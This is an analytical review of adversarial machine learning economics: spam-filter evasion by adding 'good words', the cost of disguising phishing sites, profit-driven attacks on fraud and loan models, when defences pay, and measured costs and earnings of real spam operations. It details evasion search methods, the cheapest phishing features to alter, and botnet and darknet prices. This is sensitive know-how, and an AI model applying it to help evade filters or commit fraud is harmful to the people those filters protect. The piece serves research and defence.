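| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

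In every row, at least half the disguises cost no more than 17% above the minimum, and the worst cost 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start because the spammer never found a word whose change flipped the verdict. Those were 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought that starting from a different pair of messages would probably solve this.

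### What the test messages cost

A spammer who counts only word changes would choose the dictionary, because it requires the fewest changes against either filter. Against naive Bayes, however, the list of common words requires only 11 more changes and 236,000 fewer test messages, so the dictionary requires more than 21,000 extra tests for each word change it saves.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, considered when such a search is worthwhile. They judged 100,000 tests reasonable if the results get 10 million emails past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. At the first example's rate of one test per 100 emails, a spammer would need to send about 26 million emails to justify 261,000 tests. The dictionary search disguises only one message, so those emails would all have to use the same template.

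The second paper, which uses the same Hotmail data, therefore looks for lists of words that work in many different messages. A spammer can compile such a list without testing the filter, by comparing word frequencies in spam with those in ordinary English, such as old Reuters news articles. The spammer can also take a message just above the threshold, add one dictionary word at a time and keep the words that get it delivered. A longer search also ranks these words by strength. The next table shows how many words from each list would get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter.

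| Method | Words added | Test messages |
|---|---|---|
| Compare word frequencies | 112 | 0 |
| Keep the first words that work | 59 | 3,083 |
| Keep the strongest words | 29 | 61,982 |

The short search takes about 58 tests for each word it saves, and the long search takes another 1,963 tests for each additional word. Suppose one test costs as much as adding one word to 1,000 emails. The short search then breaks even after about 58,000 emails, and the long search's extra tests break even after about 2 million.

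These totals assume that the word list keeps working. The naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam when the spammer used the strongest words. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with extra weight on altered messages, it blocked slightly more spam than before the attack, even though the spammer was still using the same list. Retraining therefore raises the cost of each disguised message, because the spammer must spread the cost of the search over fewer emails. Adding random errors to the filter's verdicts works less well, since the spammer can repeat each test and average the results.

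### A price list for phishing sites

Phishing depends on speed, so the time a change takes can matter more than the money it costs. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases the cost of changing a website on time, with one unit for a change an attacker can make within a day and four for one that takes several weeks. The paper cites earlier measurements in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours.

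They used a public collection of 11,055 websites, of which 4,898 are phishing sites. Each website is described by 30 features, and each feature is −1 if typical of phishing, 0 if neutral and +1 if typical of legitimate sites. The attacker may raise these values but not lower them.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Price of one step | Price from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Link destinations, form handling, certificate | 1 | 2 |
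| Semi-domain | Registration length, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, DNS records, traffic | 4 | 8 |

A second, strict price list is the same except that no infrastructure feature can reach +1 at any price.

For each phishing site, the team calculated the minimal evasion cost, which is the lowest total cost of changes that make a classifier accept the site. Their search is similar to the A\* method of Kulynych and colleagues, but without an estimate of the remaining cost. It finds the exact minimum but stops beyond a total cost of 18.

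The attacks targeted logistic regression and three methods that combine many decision trees, using 300 phishing sites that all four had detected. The AUC in the table is the probability that a classifier rates a random phishing site as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. The last two columns give the share of all changes that affected the three features the attacker changed most.

| Classifier | AUC | Median cost | Middle half of costs | Top three, basic prices | Top three, strict prices |
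|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Random forest | 0.993 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Gradient boosted trees | 0.990 | 2 | 2 | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| XGBoost | 0.995 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 81.5% | 78.4% |

All four classifiers are nearly perfect on unaltered sites, and for each the median cost of changing a site's classification is 2. That is the cost of moving one surface feature from −1 to +1, or two surface features by one step each. The full budget of 18 was enough to change the classification of every site.

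According to the paper's summary, the share of the three main features is over 80%. This is correct under the basic costs, but XGBoost falls just short under the strict ones. The three features may also differ between classifiers. For gradient boosted trees, they are the certificate, where the page's links lead and how its form is handled. Thaçi and colleagues explain that links are suspicious if they lead to another domain or nowhere, and that a form is suspicious if it sends a visitor's data to another domain.

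Attackers need few tests to learn about the classifier here. Allagan and colleagues also simulated attackers who could make only 50, 100 or 500 tests. With all 30 features and the basic prices, the share of sites that resisted an attacker with a budget of 2 was at most 8 percentage points higher than under the exact search. The attacker has only 30 features to explore, compared with 23,000 words in the Hotmail experiment.

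### The cost floor

Allagan and colleagues explain the identical medians with a proposition. Let c be the lowest price of any single permitted change, and let α be the share of detected phishing sites that can get past the classifier with one change at that price. Then

P(minimal evasion cost ≤ c) ≥ α

Each of these sites can get past the classifier at cost c, so its minimal cost is at most c. These sites make up a share α of the total, so if α is at least one half, the median cost is also at most c. The team concludes that a better classifier cannot raise this limit, and that the owner has to change the features or make them more expensive to alter.

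The proposition is correct, but it does not explain the median of 2. The lowest possible cost is 1, and with all 30 features only 31% of sites can evade detection at that cost. The proposition therefore limits the cost for those sites but not the median. It does determine the median for one reduced set of seven surface features, where 62% of sites can evade at a cost of 1, so the median is 1. The median of 2 shared by four classifiers on the full set is an experimental finding about those four.

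α also depends on the classifier. A classifier that ignored surface features would have an α of zero at a price of 1, and every evasion would cost at least 3, but the classifier would be less accurate. The classifier at the equilibrium found by Balcan and colleagues likewise ignores the features that an attacker can easily change. The proposition rules out a classifier that is expensive to evade even though many sites are one low-cost change away from acceptance.

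### How much depends on the prices

The median of 2 reflects the choice of unit. When Allagan and colleagues multiplied the surface prices by two, three and four, the median for gradient boosted trees rose to 4, 6 and 8. It stayed at 2 when they varied every price at random by up to 20%, and when they halved or doubled the prices of the other two groups.

After the fourfold increase, one step on a surface feature costs 4, as much as one on an infrastructure feature and more than one on a semi-domain feature. Links, forms and certificates still accounted for 82% of the changes, although attackers who chose them only for their low cost should have switched to other features. Apparently the classifier relies on these three so heavily that few other changes can alter its output. The paper attributes robustness to the economics of features rather than to the complexity of the model, but this result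 suggests that what the model has learned matters as well.

The cost assigned to changing the certificate looks too low. The team treats the certificate as a surface feature because anyone can get one free within a day. *Using network structure and community detection to discover important website features* (Negahdari Kia, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same collection, but counts a certificate as a sign of legitimacy only if it has a valid issuer and is more than a year old. A campaign that lasts a day cannot meet that condition, though it may still get the neutral value.

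This cost matters most in a test with eight features, chosen mainly because they are hard to change. Accuracy fell from 93–97% to 87–90%, but the median cost stayed at 2 because the certificate was still one of the eight. The attacker changed it first on at least 97% of sites. Under the strict costs, 17% to 19% of sites could no longer evade the three tree-based classifiers, mostly because their certificates already had the best value and the attacker had no low-cost features left to improve. Every site could still evade logistic regression. When the team assigned the certificate the cost of a semi-domain feature, the median rose to 3 with the eight features but stayed at 2 with all 30, where the attacker could change other surface features instead.

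The study also restricts the attacker to removing suspicious features. An attacker who could also add innocent-looking ones would have more options, so the minimal costs would either stay the same or fall.

The listed costs measure only time and effort. According to Thaçi and colleagues, phishers put dashes in domain names to make visitors believe they are on a genuine site. Removing the dash has a listed cost of at most 2, but the new name may deceive fewer people. Changing a form so that it no longer sends data to another domain doesn't have this drawback, because visitors don't normally see where their data goes.

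## What the attacker gains, and when an attack pays

In the 2004 experiments, the spammer gained 20 for each otherwise blocked message that got through, whatever it advertised. A single value may be reasonable for mass advertising, where each copy of a message earns about the same on average, but not for payment fraud. A thief who gets a $2,000 purchase approved gains ten times as much as one who gets $200 approved, and can afford to spend more on avoiding detection.

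Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, built attacks and defences around such differences. They worked with tabular data, which are records with separate fields, such as the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. Much research on robust classifiers concerns images and requires an altered image to look like the original. The team argued that this requirement makes little sense for a payment, because swapping an Android phone for an iPhone has a price, but nobody can say whether it is a small change.

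### A separate budget for each input

Kireev and colleagues define a *cost-bounded* attacker as one with the same budget ε for every input x. This attacker looks for any altered version x′ that costs no more than ε and is misclassified. The budget doesn't depend on the gain, so an attacker with a budget of $10 will spend up to $10 to steal $5.

A *utility-bounded* attacker looks at the profit instead. Let g(x) be the gain from input x and c(x, x′) the feature-change cost. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit reaches a chosen margin τ:

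g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the alterations leave the gain as it was, g(x′) equals g(x), and rearranging gives

c(x, x′) ≤ ε(x), where ε(x) = g(x) − τ

The attacker now has a separate budget for each input, and these budgets differ only because the gains differ. When τ is zero, this is the 2004 rule with a different ΔU_A for each message, except that this attacker also accepts breaking even.

In the payments test, the team priced appearing to use a different device at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of card at $20. The table shows what an attacker can afford at these prices.

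| Payment | Budget if τ = 0 | Affordable changes | Budget if τ = $10 | Affordable changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | Device, email | $5 | Device, email |
| $25 | $25 | All three | $15 | Device, email |
| $200 | $200 | All three | $190 | All three |

### Where the dollar figures came from

Kireev and colleagues used three public collections.

| Collection | Size | Attacker's aim | Gain |
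|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 3,400 accounts | Pass a bot off as a person | Number of followers |
| IEEECIS | About 600,000 payments | Get a fraudulent payment approved | Amount of the payment |
| HomeCredit | 300,000 loan applicants | Get a home loan approved | Size of the loan |

The gains come from the records, but the team had to supply the prices, which it based on hypothetical scenarios. The $20 for a card and $10 for a SIM card were going rates on US darknet markets, and the prices for Twitter accounts were estimates from similar sources. The prices for changing a device or an email domain reflect the team's view that both take little effort. The team says it invented some of the loan prices for illustration, such as $1,000 for a fake diploma.

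The price of a better credit score is the most complicated. Some people pay a stranger with a good credit record to share credit with them. The team assumed that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, so a given improvement costs more when the score is already high.

Counting the whole loan as gain also assumes that the borrower repays nothing. The resulting profits depend on all these choices, none of which is based on a fraudster's financial records.

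### Searching for a profitable change

To find attacks, the team used the greedy heuristic for the knapsack problem. At each step, the program tries every change to a single feature and picks the one that moves the classifier's score furthest towards the desired verdict per dollar. It stops when the classifier gives that verdict or no further change fits the budget.

This shortcut can produce an attack that costs more than necessary, as it did in the example with changes A, B and C. Here, though, the median attack across all models cost the minimum possible. The average was 1.8 times the minimum, because a few attacks cost over 100 times as much as necessary. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one mostly took longer without raising the success rate.

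In the Twitter data, many attacks that could succeed would lose money. Averaged over three kinds of model, an attacker with $1,000 to spend on each account could change the verdict on 80% of them, but one who had to break even could do so on only 22%, since most accounts had too few followers to repay the expense. On the payments, a $30 budget and the break-even rule gave almost the same success rate, about 56%. All three changes together cost only $20.30, which most payments could evidently cover.

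The most vulnerable payment model was TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Without any defence, attacks on it succeeded for nearly every test payment, with an average profit of $125 per successful attack. For the other two models, the average was as low as about $10. These figures subtract the price of the changes, but not the cost of testing the model thousands of times during the search or the risk of arrest.

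### Training against budgets and against profits

Adversarial training is a common defence. A program alters each training example so that the model errs as badly as possible, adjusts the model to get the altered example right, and repeats this many times. The greedy search takes seconds for each example, which is too slow for training. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker make fractional changes, which a faster method can find by following the model's gradients. With $10, the simulated attacker can turn a debit card halfway into a $20 credit card, which a real attacker with the same budget couldn't buy. A real attacker could make the same changes to a payment with $1, $3 or $10, but training with these budgets produces different models.

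Every training example gets the same budget when the attacker is cost-bounded. When the attacker is utility-bounded, an example's budget is g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative, so a larger τ means a weaker defence. With τ at $1 million, for example, the program alters only the applications for loans above $1 million.

A defence also has to beat the crude alternative of ignoring every feature the attacker can change. On TwitterBot this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so the team saw no room for a more sophisticated defence. Accuracy fell more on the payments, from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on the loans, from 68.0% to 55.6%.

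Both forms of training worked when the defender assumed the right kind of attacker. On the loan data, training with τ set to $1 million reduced the success rate of attacks by 40% without lowering accuracy. The team then tested each defence against the other kind of attacker.

Training against a uniform budget helped against profit-seeking attackers on the payment data. On the loan data it made little difference, and some settings raised the attacker's average profit. The paper's example is a model trained with a budget of $4,000, although its list of settings doesn't include that value. A uniform budget protects small loans as much as large ones, so the most lucrative frauds can remain feasible.

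That rise in profit is an average over successful attacks only, so it can occur even when the attackers' total profit falls. Suppose attackers can get two loans, one of $100,000 and one of $900,000, for an average gain of $500,000. A defence that stops only the smaller fraud raises the average to $900,000, although the total falls from $1,000,000 to $900,000. The result shows that the defence protected the wrong loans, but not that fraud became more lucrative overall.

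The opposite mismatch did less harm, since models trained against profit still resisted cost-bounded attackers better than undefended models did on both collections. At equal accuracy, profit-seeking attackers consistently made less profit against these models than against models trained against a budget. Against cost-bounded attackers, neither kind of training was consistently better. The team recommends training against profit when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. The defender still needs to estimate the costs and gains, which the team calls the main limitation of its work.

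The training also requires a model with gradients. *FraudBench* (2026) points out that fraud detection relies heavily on boosted decision trees, which have no gradients that the training could use. *TabularBench* (Simonetto and Ghamizi, 2024) introduced a standard set of robustness tests for neural networks on tabular data. *FraudBench* extends this kind of testing to trees, to data in which fraud is rare, and to attackers with unequal abilities.

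### When evading detection lowers the gain

Suppose a fraud detector blocks a $2,000 purchase but would approve one of $500. The thief can get past it by buying less, which costs nothing but gives up $1,500. Since the gain g(x′) now differs from g(x), the original input alone no longer determines the attacker's budget.

A simple fix is to count the lost gain as a cost, which makes the full cost of a change c(x, x′) + g(x) − g(x′). Buying less then costs the thief $1,500, which he can compare with the $20 cost of a new card. The 2004 model included lost sales in W in much the same way.

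The fix fails if a change can raise the gain. If a thief can increase a $200 purchase to $2,000 and still get it approved, the full cost of the change is −$1,800, but the proofs behind the 2004 filter require every change to have a positive cost. The 2004 spammer also doesn't change a message that the filter would already deliver, but this thief would gain $1,800 by changing a purchase that would already be approved.

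Kireev and colleagues tested a mild version of this, in which attackers could also change the amount of a payment but paid $1 for every dollar they added. Raising the amount therefore left the profit unchanged. Undefended models did about as badly as before. Models trained against profit still did better than undefended ones, but some with a weak defence (a large τ) resisted attacks better than some with a strong one. The team suspects this is because the training assumed a constant gain.

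If a message loses value quickly as it is altered, the attacker may do best to send it unchanged and rely on a lenient filter. In the simulations by Kantarcioglu and colleagues, an undisguised spam message earned the attacker an average of 0.61 out of a possible 1 when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for delivering spam, because the filter then let so much spam through. The best disguise they found raised this only to 0.63, even when each change reduced profit at the lower of the two rates they tested.

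### Penalties, running costs and fixed costs

In the game by Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer has to send every message, so a penalty for blocked messages only makes the spammer spend more on disguises. A spammer who could hold messages back and knew the filter's verdicts in advance would never incur the penalty. The penalty can therefore deter only an attacker who can hold messages back and is unsure whether they will get through.

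Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, analysed an attacker of that kind. Each attack has a running cost O, such as computing time. It succeeds with probability p and then earns R₊, and otherwise it costs a further R₋. The expected payoff is

p · R₊ − (1 − p) · R₋ − O

which is positive when

p > (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

If success earns 20 and each attack costs 1, an attacker who faces no penalty needs a success rate above 5% to profit. If each failed attack also brings a penalty of 20, the rate must exceed 21/40, or 52.5%. Samsinger and colleagues thought most such crimes go unpunished and running costs are small compared with the reward. Under those assumptions, the threshold is close to zero, and a rational attacker always attacks.

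A penalty also deters less if a detected attacker keeps the proceeds, as in the game by Dritsoula and colleagues. With the same numbers, an attack then pays 20 − 1 − 20(1 − p), which is positive for any p above 5%. The penalty of 20 therefore deters no more than taking back the proceeds alone would.

Attackers also have fixed costs, such as studying the target or training an imitation of its model. Samsinger and colleagues assume that the attacker pays these costs in any case, so the costs never affect the decision, but they acknowledge that others might dispute this simplification. If an attacker can avoid a fixed cost by staying out, as a spammer can avoid searching for good words, the attacker has to earn that cost back through attacks. With an even chance of success and no penalty, the attacker in the example earns 9 per attack on average, so a fixed cost of 9,000 takes more than 1,000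 attacks to turn a profit.

In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues explored the game over a wide range of costs and rewards. They found that a rational attacker may choose cheap, crude methods that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice, such as applying a single alteration to many inputs. They also concluded that a rational defender would hide as much of its system as possible, which raises the attacker's costs. Hardt and colleagues had doubted that such secrecy lasts.

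### When a defence pays

Defences have a price too, because a model trained to resist attacks usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let Δacc be the accuracy that the defended model loses on unattacked inputs, and Δrob the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. If a share ρ of all inputs are attacks, the defence loses (1 − ρ)Δacc and gains ρΔrob. It is worthwhile when

ρ > Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

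Samsinger and colleagues applied this to published results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one well-known case, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The defended model was better only if attacks made up more than about 17% of the inputs. For a second set of defended models, the threshold was about 10%, and the version its developers recommended was best only above 30%. The team thought attackers might control as little as 1% of inputs, and at that rate none of these defences would be worth using.

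Email is different, since spam made up about 45% of it in 2025 by Kaspersky's count. But the formula also assumes that every error costs the same. If an error on an unattacked input costs k times as much as an error on an attacked one, k·Δacc replaces Δacc. With k at 5.5, a defence's threshold of 17% attacked inputs rises to 53%. In fraud detection, a missed attack may cost more than an error on an unattacked input. If it costs ten times as much, the 17% threshold falls to 2%.

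### Attackers who want particular errors

A photograph of a dog in CIFAR-10 can be misclassified as any of nine other classes, and adversarial training guards against all nine errors. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, point out that few real attackers would want every possible error. An online seller, for example, may want a product to look more expensive, but never cheaper. Similarly, the 2004 spammer gains when spam is delivered, but not when legitimate mail is blocked.

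The table u(y, y′) records the opponent's gains. An entry is 1 if the opponent gains when the classifier mistakes class y for class y′, and 0 otherwise. A single-target opponent wants exactly one wrong answer for each true class, such as "truck" for every dog. Changing the image does not reduce the opponent's gain, but the opponent may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range.

Ehrenberg and colleagues first measured how an adversarially trained model performs against different opponents:

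| Opponent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wants any error | 45.5% |
| Wants any of three errors per class (average) | 58.5% |
| Wants one error per class (average) | 69.9% |
| None (clean images) | 79.8% |

A normally trained model gets 93.1% of clean images right and almost none under attack. The defense lowers accuracy on clean images by 13.3 points, even though the attacker it prepares for may never appear. Accuracy against single-target attackers ranges from 59.8% for the hardest to 77.3% for the easiest.

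*Strategic training* simulates only the attacks that the expected opponent would want. If the defender knows only that the opponent belongs to a certain group, the defender trains the model against its worst member. The next table compares the two methods on the same kind of network. The fourth column gives the accuracy against the expected opponent.

| Errors the opponent wants | Training | Clean images | Expected opponent | Opponent who wants any error |
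|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random error per class | Adversarial | 79.8% | 68.6% | 45.5% |
| One random error per class | Strategic | 90.6% | 76.6% | 30.2% |
| Animal for another animal, or vehicle for another vehicle | Adversarial | 79.8% | 49.6% | 45.5% |
| Animal for another animal, or vehicle for another vehicle | Strategic | 78.9% | 52.5% | 40.7% |
| Animal for vehicle, or vehicle for animal | Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
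| Animal for vehicle, or vehicle for animal | Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

Strategic training helps least when the opponent wants similar classes confused, such as a cat classified as a dog. An attacker who wants any error mostly chooses similar classes, so adversarial training already prepares for them. Strategic training also helped on a dataset of road signs. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, it helped in most tests, but one type of network did no better with it against opponents who wanted errors between dissimilar classes.

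Combining these results with the formula from Samsinger and colleagues shows that knowing the opponent's aim makes training worthwhile at lower attack rates. Against a random single-target opponent, adversarial training is worthwhile only if attacks exceed 16% of inputs, while strategic training is worthwhile from 3%. For VGG, another network that Ehrenberg and colleagues tested, the thresholds are closer, at 27% and 20%.

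### Guessing the incentives wrongly

In the last column of the table, a model trained against one random error per class gets only 30.2% right when the opponent wants any error, compared with 45.5% after adversarial training. An opponent who knows what the defender assumed can aim for the errors that the training left out. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on a VGG network trained only against confusions between animals and vehicles. When the opponent wanted confusions within each group instead, the network got 23.8% right, compared with 46.4% for an adversarially trained network.

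They also tried hedging by training against the expected opponent part of the time and against random single-target opponents the rest of the time. Even with random opponents 80% of the time, the model beat adversarial training when the guess about the opponent was right. But no mixture did as well as adversarial training when the guess was wrong and the actual opponent was the worst possible.

A defender can sometimes learn an attacker's incentives from past attacks. In a simulation with single-target opponents, the defender could identify every target from an undefended model's errors. The errors of an adversarially trained model identified the target of only 54% of attacks, because the model resists many attacks and some of its errors are unrelated to what the opponent wanted. Pooling the attacks on each class still recovered 90% of the opponent's table. The defender could recover the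 whole table from the exact alteration made to each image, but finding that alteration requires the original image.

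## What real spammers pay and earn

Dalvi and colleagues assumed the figures in their experiments, such as a gain of 20 and a price of 1 per added word. Researchers later obtained real figures by infiltrating a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control), buying goods advertised in spam, and studying records from spammers' own servers and databases. The data come from 2007 to 2010 and mostly concern the sale of drugs such as Viagra without a prescription. The prices are long out of date, but they show what a spammer has to pay for and how each cost grows.

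### What 348 million messages earned

The operators of the Storm botnet sent orders to infected computers through other infected computers that served as relays. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, ran eight of these relays and replaced the links in the outgoing spam. Anyone who clicked reached a copy of the advertised pharmacy on the team's server. The copy worked as far as the checkout, where it showed an error page instead of asking for card details. The team counted each attempt to check out as a sale, although some of these customers might have changed their minds or had a card declined.

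The table follows the pharmacy campaign from 21 March to 15 April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.0000081% |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages sent. With so few sales, a campaign with a true average of anywhere from 19 to 40 could easily have produced 28 by chance, so the expected revenue could be between about $5 and $11 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues also warned against applying their rate to other campaigns.

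The gain in the 2004 model is harder to calculate, because it is the value of getting one message past the filter, and a mail server may accept a message but then put it in the junk folder. In the team's test accounts, 0.131% of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox behind a commercial filter, 0.007% at Gmail, 0.002% at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. If every recipient had been behind the commercial filter, each message in an inbox would have brought in 0.6 cents. At Gmail's rate, the figure would have been 11.5 cents.

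Both figures are probably wrong, because the team also found many small mail domains with no effective protection, and some of the buyers probably had mailboxes there. A spammer who sells mainly to unprotected mailboxes has little reason to disguise messages. The spammer modeled in 2004 faces a single filter, but a real one sends the same campaign to thousands of mail systems and can ignore the difficult ones.

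### Whether the campaign paid for itself

A spammer who advertised someone else's shop received only part of the revenue. Kanich and colleagues assumed half, which leaves the spammer $3.93 per million messages. They cited a 2008 trade-press report that put the retail price of sending spam at just under $80 per million. At that price, the campaign would have cost about $28,000 to send and earned the spammer about $1,400. The spammer would have needed about 570 sales to break even, instead of 28.

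Large customers could pay much less. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, draws on data from 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, another botnet. The researchers gained access to them in August 2010, after reporting the botnet to its hosting companies. They also had a copy of Spamdot.biz, an invitation-only forum with 1,929 registered spammers and suppliers. Sellers there charged $100 to $500 to send a million messages, but a customer could rent a botnet capable of sending 100 million a day for $10,000 a month. At full capacity for 30 days, that is $3.33 per million.

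The next table combines these prices with the 2008 response rate to show what a spammer would have left per million messages on a commission of 50%, and on the 40% that SpamIt, a large pharmacy program, paid.

| Way of sending | Cost per million | Left from a 50% commission | Left from a 40% commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail price, 2008 | $80.00 | −$76.07 | −$76.86 |
| Lowest retail price, 2010 | $100.00 | −$96.07 | −$96.86 |
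| Rented botnet at full capacity, 2010 | $3.33 | +$0.60 | −$0.19 |

Even in the best case, profit is close to zero. A month of sending would make about $1,800 in profit at the higher commission and lose about $600 at the lower one. Both amounts are well within the uncertainty from having only 28 sales, and neither includes the cost of addresses.

Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues favoured the explanation that its operators were advertising for themselves and so had no rent to pay. The pharmacy campaign went to almost exactly the same mix of mail domains as the messages that spread Storm itself, and only the botnet's owners would have had reason to send those. Their main expense would then be labour, which the team guessed was equivalent to two or three good programmers and which does not depend on the number of messages sent.

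The cost of sending does not affect which disguise the spammer in the 2004 game chooses. If sending costs s, a delivered message is worth 20 − s and a blocked one −s, so getting a message past the filter still gains 20. The cost does determine whether a campaign is worth running, but the 2004 game does not let the spammer decide that. A filter could therefore stop some spam by making the campaign unprofitable, even if each disguise would still be worth its cost. A filter could also increase spam, because a spammer who has a botnet and pays nothing per message can make up for blocked mail by sending more.

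### Where the customers' money went

Pharmacy spammers usually worked for an *affiliate program*. The program ran the shop, collected payments and had the drugs shipped, while independent advertisers called affiliates brought in customers for a commission. Feuding programs hacked each other, and their records leaked. *PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analyses records of $185 million in sales by three programs. SpamIt used email, its sister program GlavMed relied mainly on search engines, and RX-Promotion was their rival. The researchers had earlier made test purchases from all three and found every order in the right database, which is good evidence that the records are genuine.

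The table gives the main expenses as shares of sales. The domain and hosting figures in the first column cover May 2009 to April 2010.

| | GlavMed and SpamIt, 2009 | RX-Promotion, March to September 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $67.7 million | $7.8 million |
| Commissions to affiliates | 36.8% | 38.1% |
| Drugs and shipping | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | about 10% | 13.2% |
| Domain names | 0.8% | 1.5% |
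| Servers and hosting | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Left for the owners | 10–20% | 16.3% |

The figure for the owners' share at GlavMed and SpamIt comes from chat logs between the owner and the lead operator. None of these accounts includes the cost of writing or sending spam, because affiliates paid for that out of their commissions. The average SpamIt order was about $135, so a typical commission would be about $50. This is close to the $49 per sale implied by the Storm experiment if the spammer keeps half.

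Domain names and hosting were both small expenses. Spending on domains rose with revenue, presumably because more advertising meant that more domains were blacklisted and had to be replaced. Spending on hosting was similar for GlavMed and SpamIt, which suggests a largely fixed cost.

Returning customers accounted for 38% of SpamIt's revenue, so each dollar from first orders was followed by another 61 cents from later ones. If a spammer received commission on those too, and the Storm experiment had counted only first orders, income at the 40% rate would rise from $3.14 to about $5.07 per million messages, enough to make the rented botnet profitable. A model that counts only the immediate sale from a delivered message can therefore underestimate the spammer's gain.

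The gain also varied greatly between spammers. The median affiliate earned $3,320 a year at SpamIt and $292 at GlavMed. In each of the three programs, the top tenth of affiliates brought in 75% to 90% of the revenue. The top five affiliates across the programs each earned more than $1 million within twelve months.

Owning a large botnet did not guarantee a place among them. The operator of Storm and a later botnet received only $169,000 for advertising SpamIt directly. Kanich and colleagues had extrapolated from their experiment that Storm's pharmacy spam might bring its senders about $1.75 million a year. The two figures may be compatible, since McCoy and colleagues point out that botnet owners could also advertise for other programs or rent out their machines. Still, the lower figure is a reason not to rely heavily on the extrapolation.

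### Three banks

A spammer earns money from a sale only if somebody can collect the payment. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the message to the payment between August and October 2010. They collected nearly a billion links and identified 45 programs and shop brands that sold drugs, software or imitation luxury goods. They attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 received card authorisation, and only 13 banks handled these transactions.

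| Resource | Concentration | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Less than $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company had just over 10% | From $30 a month for a virtual server |
| Payment | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | At least five days, setup fees and money held back against problems |

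The team weighted the shares by spam volume and assumed that all shops in a program used the same bank, because nearly all of the team's purchases indicated this. In four more months of orders, the team found only one new bank. Registrars and hosting companies were easy to replace, but few banks would knowingly process such payments.

In May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, an Icelandic bank closed the accounts through which RX-Promotion took payments for controlled drugs. These drugs brought in 48% of the program's revenue when it could take card payments for them. The program's payment processor took about twelve weeks to arrange new accounts in Azerbaijan. RX-Promotion's financial records show that it lost money in at least one month of that period, but in September, its best month, it kept over 30% of revenue.

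In the 2004 model, payment failures reduce the value of a delivered message. If half of all payments fail, a gain of 20 falls to 10, and the spammer can profitably add at most 9 words instead of 19. Fewer spam messages are then worth disguising, even with the same filter. The filter's owner can't control payment failures, and neither the 2004 game nor its successors include a player who can.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of transaction with the banks identified. They thought a few test purchases could update the list of banks in less time than a seller would need to find a new one. They expected the obstacles to be political. The sales were not clearly illegal in the banks' own countries, so pressing those banks to stop would probably be slow.

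### Which costs fit a price per feature

The ledger below sorts a spammer's costs by how they grow. The feature-change cost, W, can include only costs that depend on which features the spammer changes.

| Cost | Published figure | What it grows with | Does it fit in W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | $3.33 to $500 per million messages (2010) | Messages sent or months rented | No, altered and unaltered messages cost the same |
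| Address lists | $25 to $50 per million addresses (2010) | Size of the list, which is reusable | No |
| Infected computers | $13 to $125 per thousand, by region (2010) | Number of machines and how fast blacklists find them | Only if the sender's address is a feature, and many messages share the cost |
| Domain names | Under $1 each in bulk (2010) | Number of domains blacklisted | Only if the domain is a feature, and many messages share the cost |
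| Hosting | $30 to several hundred dollars a month (2010) | Little, mostly fixed | No |
| Payment processing | 10–13% of sales (2009–2010) | Sales | No, it lowers the gain |
| Rewriting text | None in these studies | Number of templates | Yes, once divided among the copies |
| Testing against filters | Included in Cutwail's software (2010) | Length of the search | No |
| Lost response | None in these studies | Copies delivered and words changed | Yes, if each word loses a fixed amount |

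Rewriting and lost response are therefore the only costs that belong in W without a special choice of features, and none of the four studies measured either. In the simplest 2004 scenario, each added word costs one-twentieth of the gain. If that cost represents lost response, each added word drives away one in twenty of the original buyers, and twenty words drive away all of them. That rate seems high for a few harmless words at the bottom of an advertisement, but there is no measurement to check it against.

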